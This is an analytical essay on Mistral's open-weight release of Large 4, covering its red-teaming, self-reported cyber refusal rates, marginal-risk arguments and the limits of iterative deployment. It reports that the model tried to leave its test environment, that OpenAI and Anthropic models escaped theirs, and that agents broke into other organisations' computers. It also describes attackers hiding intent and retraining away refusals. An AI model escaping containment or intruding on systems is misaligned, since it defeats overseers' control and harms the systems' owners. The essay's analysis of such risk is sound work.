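Mistral set the release date before testing was over. Its announcement promised the weights by the end of the month, and both the Reuters report in CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave the date as 27 October. The weights came out on 29 October. Setting the date this early suggests that Mistral expected the testers to help improve the model rather than decide whether to release it. Since the company has published no safety framework, nobody outside it knows what finding would have stopped the release.

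The model also changed during testing. Three weeks of extra training raised its coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mistral's figures rose from 28 per cent for the preview to 41 per cent for the published model. It is unclear whether the testers saw the stronger version, or for how long. A tester who finished in the second week would have examined a noticeably weaker model than the one people can now download. Mistral could have avoided this by freezing the model before the red-teaming began, but it would then have published a less capable one.

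Franzen also reported that the original training took roughly two months on 4,000 chips (Mistral's own count is 3,800). The announcement did not say how long training took. At the speeds assumed earlier, 3,800 chips would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in 37 days, so two months of training would put the model above it. The estimate from training text still puts the model below the threshold.

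### The refusal rate

When Mistral AI released the weights, it reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company had measured among open models.

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused, according to Mistral |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
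| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

Mistral took the requests from the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. AgentHarm tests whether a model will use software tools to carry out a harmful task in several steps, which is closer to how a criminal might use Large 4 than asking a single question in a chat window.

The small differences at the top of the table mean little. Mistral didn't state the number of prompts with the chart, and general test sets often have only a few on any one subject. If one of the three sets had ten cyber prompts and Mistral weighted the sets equally, a single changed answer would move the average by more than three points, enough to put Kimi K3 level with Large 4 or to erase the improvement since the preview. The gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much too wide to explain this way.

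Repeating the test after the extra training was still useful, because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. According to Mistral's figures, that didn't happen.

Developers have known these sets for years, and most of the requests in them are openly harmful. Mistral Small 4, an earlier model, refused nearly all of the requests in one small outside test but clearly fewer in a much larger one, so Large 4 might also refuse a smaller share on a larger and more varied set. The 96.6 per cent figure applies only to the model as Mistral published it, before anyone has retrained it.

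The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs some of the capability tests that Mistral quotes, so KIberblick slightly overstated the case when it wrote that all the test figures came from Mistral. The refusal rate did come from Mistral, and no outsider seems to have checked it.

### Why Mistral wants a model that says yes

Mistral also argues that refusals do harm in cybersecurity. A company that learns of a possible flaw in its software often has to reproduce it to prove it is real before fixing it, and an attacker would start the same way. Closed models tend to block requests for help with this. According to Mistral, attackers increasingly use tricks to get around those blocks, so the safeguards hinder legitimate users more than attackers. Mistral adds that a hospital or bank has a second security problem if its supplier cuts off its access during an attack.

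Its best evidence is a test by Artificial Analysis in which a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. The preview of Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

The result supports Mistral's complaint about refusals but does not show that its model is more skilled, because a refusal does not reveal how well Claude or Astra would have done. The test is also part of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, on which Mistral advertised a place among the top five models in the world. Closed models lose points on the index when they refuse, so the ranking overstates Large 4's relative ability. That may reasonably not matter to a defender with urgent work, who cannot use a model that refuses to do it.

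The preview also solved 37 of the 40 exercises (93 per cent) in Cybench, which are taken from security competitions. Mistral called this one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model. (ITPro wrote that the closed models had scored near zero on Cybench, but Mistral's remark about those models appears to refer to the test of reproducing and patching a flaw.) Competition exercises have known solutions, which players often publish afterwards, so a model may have seen some answers in training. Real systems are also messier, so although Large 4 is strong at this kind of puzzle, the score doesn't measure how often it could break into a well-defended company.

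### What attackers get

One objection is that attackers can download the same weights, and Mistral doesn't deny this. When the weights came out, Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said, "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He added that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

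Mistral responds that the model's built-in guardrails distinguish defensive work from malicious requests. They may do so when a request is blunt, such as one for malware to use against a named bank. But the engineer and the attacker both need to know whether a flaw is real, and an attacker can claim to be the engineer. Large 4 will check a flaw on request, which is its selling point. It can therefore refuse openly malicious requests at a high rate and still help an attacker who hides their intent. Someone who wants to remove the remaining refusals can also train them away.

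Developers can also help defenders by checking who they are before giving them access. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems, so a company can in principle get a permissive model without its attackers getting one too. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, and can change its mind. Mistral's customers include European ministries and armed forces that would rather not leave that decision to an American company, and the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave them a concrete reason not to.

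The better argument for Mistral is about marginal risk. On the Cyber Index, the published version of Large 4 scored 51 per cent, behind two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56). A criminal could download either of them, so Large 4 probably added little to what criminals could do. (Mistral's announcement includes a summary that describes Large 4 as leading open-weight models in defensive security. Its own chart contradicts this.)

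If stronger open models already exist, defenders might still need Large 4 because many European public bodies may be unwilling to run Chinese models on sensitive systems, while criminals have no such scruples. If so, a European model slightly weaker than its Chinese rivals would help defenders more than attackers, and Mistral's position would be coherent.

But the argument gets weaker with each release. Every developer can point to the others' models, and if they all do, attackers' abilities keep growing without anyone having judged the overall level acceptable. Mistral is also trying to catch up with the leading models, and it reports that the gains from further training are still accelerating. If a later model came first on the index, the company could no longer say that attackers had better options.

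Mistral has given only selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised variant of Large 4. It can choose who uses that variant and, if it runs the model itself, watch for misuse and withdraw access. How much protection this gives depends on how the variant differs from the public model. If it is mainly the public model with fewer refusals, a competent outsider could produce something similar from the published weights, but if Mistral trained it further on private data about real attacks, copying it would be much harder.

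### Attempts to leave the test environment

On the day of the preview, Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had used software to contain the attempts. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that Mistral had expected this behaviour and was able to prevent it.

When a model can run commands, developers test it in a closed-off part of a computer system so that a mistake can't damage anything else. Separate software blocks any command that reaches outside that area. Stock's brief description could fit a routine command that happened to need an internet connection, or a long search for a way around the barrier. He did not say publicly how often it happened or what task the model was working on, and Mistral doesn't seem to have published a report on it.

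He deserves some credit for mentioning it at all on launch day. It is also reassuring that Mistral expected the attempts, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. But Mistral published the weights about three weeks later, and they don't include the software that stopped the model. A small firm that downloads Large 4 and lets it fix code overnight on a machine connected to the customer database has to build its own barrier, and it would build a better one if it knew what the model had tried at Mistral.

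The episode also fits poorly with Arthur Mensch's public position. When American executives said in September that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, he called their comments self-serving. He may well be right, because rules against powerful open models would benefit companies that sell closed ones. But Mistral has an equally obvious interest in people believing there is no such threat, and its own model had shown a milder form of the behaviour that led its rivals to restrict access.

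### Compared with Mistral 7B

Mistral had released its first model three years earlier through a magnet link, with a short announcement the same day.

| | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | None mentioned at launch; a later paper gave refusals with the safety prompt on | About three weeks of red-teaming, and refusal tests on cyber requests |
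| Outside testers before release | None known | Security firms, vetted partners, state authorities |
| Documents on the day | An announcement with benchmark scores | An announcement with benchmark scores and a refusal rate, and a model card |
| Refusals | Unsafe answers to 49% of 100 plainly harmful requests, in an outside test | 96.6% of malicious cyber requests refused, in Mistral's own test |
| Power to monitor use | None over downloaded copies | Over all public use until 29 October, then only on its own servers |
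| Power to withdraw the model | None once others had the files | Complete until 29 October, then only on its own servers |

The refusal figures aren't directly comparable, because independent annotators judged Mistral 7B on subjects from suicide to fraud, while Mistral itself judged Large 4 on cyber requests alone. Still, Mistral said that Mistral 7B had no moderation, and a difference this large almost certainly reflects a change in training.

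The rest of the table shows that Mistral took more care before releasing Large 4 than it had with earlier models, but gained no more control over the model after release. If the testers had found a serious fault on 20 October, Mistral could have fixed it before anyone had a copy. Since 29 October it has been able to change only the version on its own servers. The same is true of its older open-weight models. Mistral's documentation page for Large 3 marks it as deprecated from 31 October 2026, but this doesn't affect downloaded copies.

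Large 4's size gives it some protection against misuse that Mistral 7B, which runs on a good home computer, lacks. The examples in Large 4's model card all use eight graphics processors, according to KIberblick. Renting eight would cost about €16 an hour at the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and more for the newest chips. That rules out casual misuse at home but not misuse by an organised criminal group. Removing the refusals from a model this big also takes more money and skill than retraining a small one, though only one person has to do it and share the result.

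### Checks since the release

There is still little outside evidence on Large 4, and most of it concerns ability. The French business site JDN tested the preview against GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and GLM-5.3 from China. One of the four tasks was to audit a piece of code in which JDN had hidden security flaws. JDN's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* concluded that Large 4 did very well on security and French prose but lagged on coding and analysis. The security result fits Mistral's claims, although it comes from a single piece of code. The coding and analysis results don't fit, because Mistral's announcement had claimed exceptional performance in coding and the best results among open models in finance, and JDN's analysis task used a complex financial document.

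JDN also listed a Terminal-Bench score of 22.7 per cent for the preview, whereas Mistral had announced 28.3 per cent. JDN's scores for some rivals were also lower than those Mistral later published, so a difference in how the testers set up the benchmark may explain the gap. Mistral later labelled its preview score as self-reported.

According to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. ENISA hasn't announced any results for Large 4. Neither have the governments that took part in the red-teaming, perhaps because they don't want to tell attackers what the model does well.

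The hosted version left preview on 5 November, according to Mistral's documentation, so people without expensive hardware can test it through the API. Within days of Mistral 7B's release, Paul Röttger used only a list of questions to show what it would answer. A researcher could put a similar list to Large 4 just as quickly, but testing the downloaded model after someone has trained away its refusals requires a cluster of chips and the staff to run it.

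## Does releasing openly and early let developers learn and correct mistakes?

Mistral had outsiders test Large 4 before publishing the weights. For most of its history, the company had published first and relied on the public to find faults. It has always argued that openness makes AI safer, cheaper and easier to adapt.

### Mistral's case for openness

Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the same day as Mistral 7B, calls open models "precious safeguards" against misuse. A public institution that has the weights can audit a model for flaws without the developer's consent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this among the benefits of open weights, because testers can use the same public tools as attackers.

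In November 2023 Mensch added that a large community of users finds flaws far more efficiently than a company's own red team, and that developers can then correct the open model. In his post, available in French translation in FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique sur la réglementation*, he gave the example of the open-source operating system Linux. He wrote that people consider its core code safe because millions have examined it over 32 years.

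The arithmetic supports him on rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a red team that tries 5,000 prompts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. A million conversations would produce about ten, but someone would still have to recognise one and report it.

Mensch also thought that little could go badly wrong at this stage. He called the discussion of systemic risk "very philosophical" because it assumed exponential progress, while he expected diminishing returns from making models bigger. Three years later Mistral was selling Large 4 on its ability to reproduce and patch real software flaws, so progress has been faster than his remark implied. (He did expect the field to need new methods, and reinforcement learning was arguably one.)

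The rest of the case for open release concerns power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will discuss and in what tone, while Mistral promised that application makers could set their own guardrails on its models. Mensch told the *New York Times* in 2024 that it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, according to Fortune (2024). This argument would hold even if open release taught developers nothing. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips. Mistral trains its own models on NVIDIA chips.

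### What Mensch has said about catastrophic risk

An irreversible release is easier to defend if the worst plausible outcome is mild, and Mensch has long dismissed more extreme predictions. In April 2024 he told the *New York Times* that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) He said he was an atheist and so didn't believe in AGI (Al-Sibai, *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*). In May 2024 Mistral signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks, although Mensch had written in November 2023 that the voluntary commitments then on offer had little value.

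In February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, he told French media that extreme risks were still "science fiction". According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he described the warnings of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as mostly a calculated distraction. He saw the real danger as AI's influence on how people think and vote, through tools such as ChatGPT and Grok that a few American companies control.

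Mensch took cyberattacks more seriously. Later that year he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models could orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*. He claimed that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

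By the autumn, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. In a television interview on 29 September, Mensch said the American safety debate had become a cover for some competitors' negligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*, he didn't claim that anyone had invented the problem. He said that agents with many tools are hard to predict, and that companies should monitor and contain them instead of slowing the whole industry. That same autumn, Muth reported in *Es gibt kein Doom-Szenario* ("There is no doom scenario") that Mensch considered his American rivals' drastic warnings a trick.

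In October he told the radio station France Inter that the main risk was that two or three companies could end up controlling the technology. He blamed the agents' break-ins on poor design and supervision, and said that AI was still software its operators could switch off, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

Mensch still distrusts his American rivals, as he did in 2024, but his view of the technology has changed. In February he described losing control of AI as science fiction. By the end of September he accepted that agents do unexpected things and need containment, though he saw this as an engineering problem. He also changed the main risk he named, from influence over voters to economic concentration, but both complaints are about the same few companies.

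The off switch works best for a closed model, because the operator of a downloaded model is whoever runs the copy. A careful bank will contain and monitor its own copy, but a criminal who wants to use the model to break into computers has no reason to switch it off.

Openness also has mixed effects on the danger that worried Mensch in February. It lets a newspaper choose a model whose slant it can test and change. But Tse and colleagues warn that people can run downloaded models without the hidden watermarks that identify AI-written text, which helps anyone who wants to flood an election campaign with fake comments.

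### The four steps, tried on Mistral 7B

Iterative deployment has four steps: release, observe, correct, and proceed to a stronger system.

| Step | A model on the developer's servers | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | To a few users first, if the developer chooses | To everyone at once |
| Observe | Logs of use, and outside reports | Outside reports only |
| Correct | One change reaches every user | A note on the website, and later versions that users could ignore |
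| Proceed | The developer decides what it has learned | Mixtral 8x7B, ten weeks later |

Mistral 7B was a good candidate for early release. It was small, and the best closed models were already far more capable, so its faults were unlikely to do much new harm. Mistral also promised to release stronger models "progressively and methodically", which is close to the idea of iterative deployment. But it did not stage access within a release, so it had no first group of users among whom problems could show up before access widened.

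Observing how people used the models was harder. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models usually lack the feedback and logs that closed developers use to improve their models. A company that hosts the model may share some information, but Mistral didn't open its own hosted platform until December 2023. At launch it announced a GitHub repository (a public site for sharing code) and a Discord chat channel to keep in touch with users. Programmers might well report software crashes there, but people wouldn't report their own misuse of the model, such as harassing a former partner.

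Outsiders still found the main fault quickly. Paul Röttger published his 178 questions and answers within days, and SimpleSafetyTests followed within two months. This supports Mensch's view that outsiders will examine an open model. It is weaker evidence that they do it better than a red team, because Mistral isn't known to have had one for this model, and a few employees could have written similar questions in an afternoon. Röttger also didn't need the weights, because he could have asked his questions through a chat window.

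Both tests also measured what the model would say, and nobody could observe what people did with it. About 18 months after the release of Mixtral, a later model, outside researchers reported that criminals had built a chatbot on it. They found the chatbot because the seller had advertised it.

Mistral's immediate correction was to add a statement to its documentation that the instruct model had no moderation, which was useful to anyone who read it before building a product. It later published new versions of Mistral 7B, the third in May 2024, but each user had to decide whether to switch. Tse and colleagues note that fixes to open models work only if the people building on them adopt the fixes, and nothing guarantees that they will. The people a safety fix is supposed to stop have the most reason to keep an unmoderated version.

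A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually point to the lines of code that cause it. Maintainers check the repair and add it to the official version, and the organisations that distribute Linux send it out as an update. With a language model, nobody can point to the weights that make it explain how to kill a spouse, so the usual repair is more training, which can also change other behaviour.

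Mistral 7B also had no official version that outsiders could merge their improvements into. Others made two Zephyr models from it. The first was much safer than Mistral's own instruct model, but the second lost most of that improvement.

Separate filters can help with older copies of a model. A company could put Shieldstral, Mistral AI's open-weight filter, in front of a 2023 copy of Mistral 7B. This would correct the company's product but not the model itself, so it would protect only people who choose to use a filter.

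When Mistral released Mixtral, it warned users that the model would follow any instruction. Röttger's main complaint about the first release was that Mistral hadn't openly stated the model's lack of moderation, so the company had learned to do that. It still hadn't changed the behaviour, and Mixtral was much more capable. The company knew of the criticism, but Mensch had publicly defended the first release. Users can show a developer how its model behaves, but iterative deployment corrects only what the developer accepts as a fault.

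### How much risk does a release add?

Mistral's lack of control over its models matters less if people could do the same harm without them. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The six steps they propose for assessing it can be applied to both Mistral's first model and its latest.

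| Step | Mistral 7B and fraudulent emails | Large 4 and attacks on software |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | A fraudster wants convincing emails | A criminal group wants to find and exploit a flaw |
| Risk without open models | Fraudsters write their own, or use a closed model | Skilled groups already use automated tools |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, checks by banks | Patches, layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws |
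| Evidence of added risk | No known victims | No attack publicly traced to it, but strong test results |
| Ease of defending | Filters can block an email whoever wrote it | Defenders can run the same model, if they have the chips and staff |
| Main assumption | Filters keep up with better writing | Defenders patch flaws faster than attackers use them |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six left part of the analysis out. In their own analysis, open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws. They added considerable risk when used to make fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a phone. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the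 result on images shows that their method doesn't automatically favour openness.

A few months later, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After receiving 332 public comments, the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones.

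NTIA acknowledged that its findings offered little insight into future models. It also warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model, which would be too late if the model was open. It cited Mixtral's BitTorrent release as an example of how developers lose control of a model they release.

By this standard, Mistral 7B added little risk, because most of its harmful answers repeated information already online and people could retrain other open models. The main exception is that people in a crisis who ask the model instead of a search engine lose an existing defence, the search engine's link to a hotline.

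Large 4 is harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues' low risk estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model.

Newer work challenges those assumptions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder.

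The best open models are still clearly behind the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. That casts some doubt on Mensch's claim about Mythos, although his claim was about finding flaws, and the institutes also tested whether the model could write programs to exploit them.

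The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with this work without objecting and that its safeguards didn't block it. Yet Kimi K3 had done nearly as well as Large 4 on Mistral's refusal test, in which most requests are openly malicious. Large 4's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a professional attacker who hides their purpose.

Even if Large 4 itself added little risk, small increases can compound across releases that each look acceptable when judged alone, as Tse and colleagues point out. If ten releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent, the total would rise by 63 per cent. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer has fewer ways to intervene later.

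Their guide supports Mensch's case on one point. They left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### Do lessons from weak models carry over?

Even if a million people had used Mistral 7B for a year and none had carried out a serious cyberattack with it, Mistral would have learned almost nothing about the risks of Large 4, because the smaller model was too weak to help much with such an attack. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with size, so a missing safeguard that hardly mattered in 2023 could matter a great deal in 2026.

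Supporters of early release can reply that Mistral released many models between the two, and that a new kind of harm might first appear in a mild form. That is a sensible reason to move in small steps, but it only helps if somebody notices the mild harm, and the main weakness of open release is that harm is hard to observe.

A company such as Mistral can learn from how people misuse closed models. These have had the abilities of the best open models some months earlier, and their developers keep logs. If criminals began using a hosted model for a new kind of attack, OpenAI or Anthropic might notice and report it before open models were capable of helping with it. But Mistral can learn this way only while it stays behind the leading developers and they publish what they find. The gap has been shrinking, and Mistral is trying to close it.

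### What can replace a recall?

Since Mistral can't recall a dangerous open model, it has to do more before release. The preview of Large 4 was a step in this direction, but it lasted only about three weeks. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Public use of a hosted model also can't show what people will do once they remove the safeguards.

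Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Researchers have undone some methods of making a model "forget" by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. Filtering is also a poor fit for a model that Mistral sells for its cyber skills, but it could suit material on biological weapons. Mistral discloses so little about its data that outsiders can't tell whether it filters.

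People can sometimes fix the target of an attack instead of the model. Once an engineer patches a flaw in a bank's software, no copy of Large 4 can exploit it. This makes an irreversible release easier to justify when the main danger is cyberattacks, provided that companies install patches promptly. Instructions for making a dangerous virus have no equivalent patch, and Mistral has published no tests of whether Large 4 can provide them.

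### The Chinese alternatives

Mistral's simplest reply to all these objections is that stronger Chinese open models already exist. A criminal could switch to them as easily as Mistral's own customers have. The chief executive of Ecosia, a German search engine, said that replacing Mistral's models with Chinese ones had halved its costs and improved performance overall, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.

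This is a good argument about the harm that Large 4 adds, but it doesn't show that anyone learns from the release or can correct it. It also depends on Chinese developers not changing their behaviour. In August 2026, two months before the Large 4 preview, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, others then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A Chinese developer might one day withhold a dangerous model altogether, and the argument would fail if Mistral then published an equally strong one.
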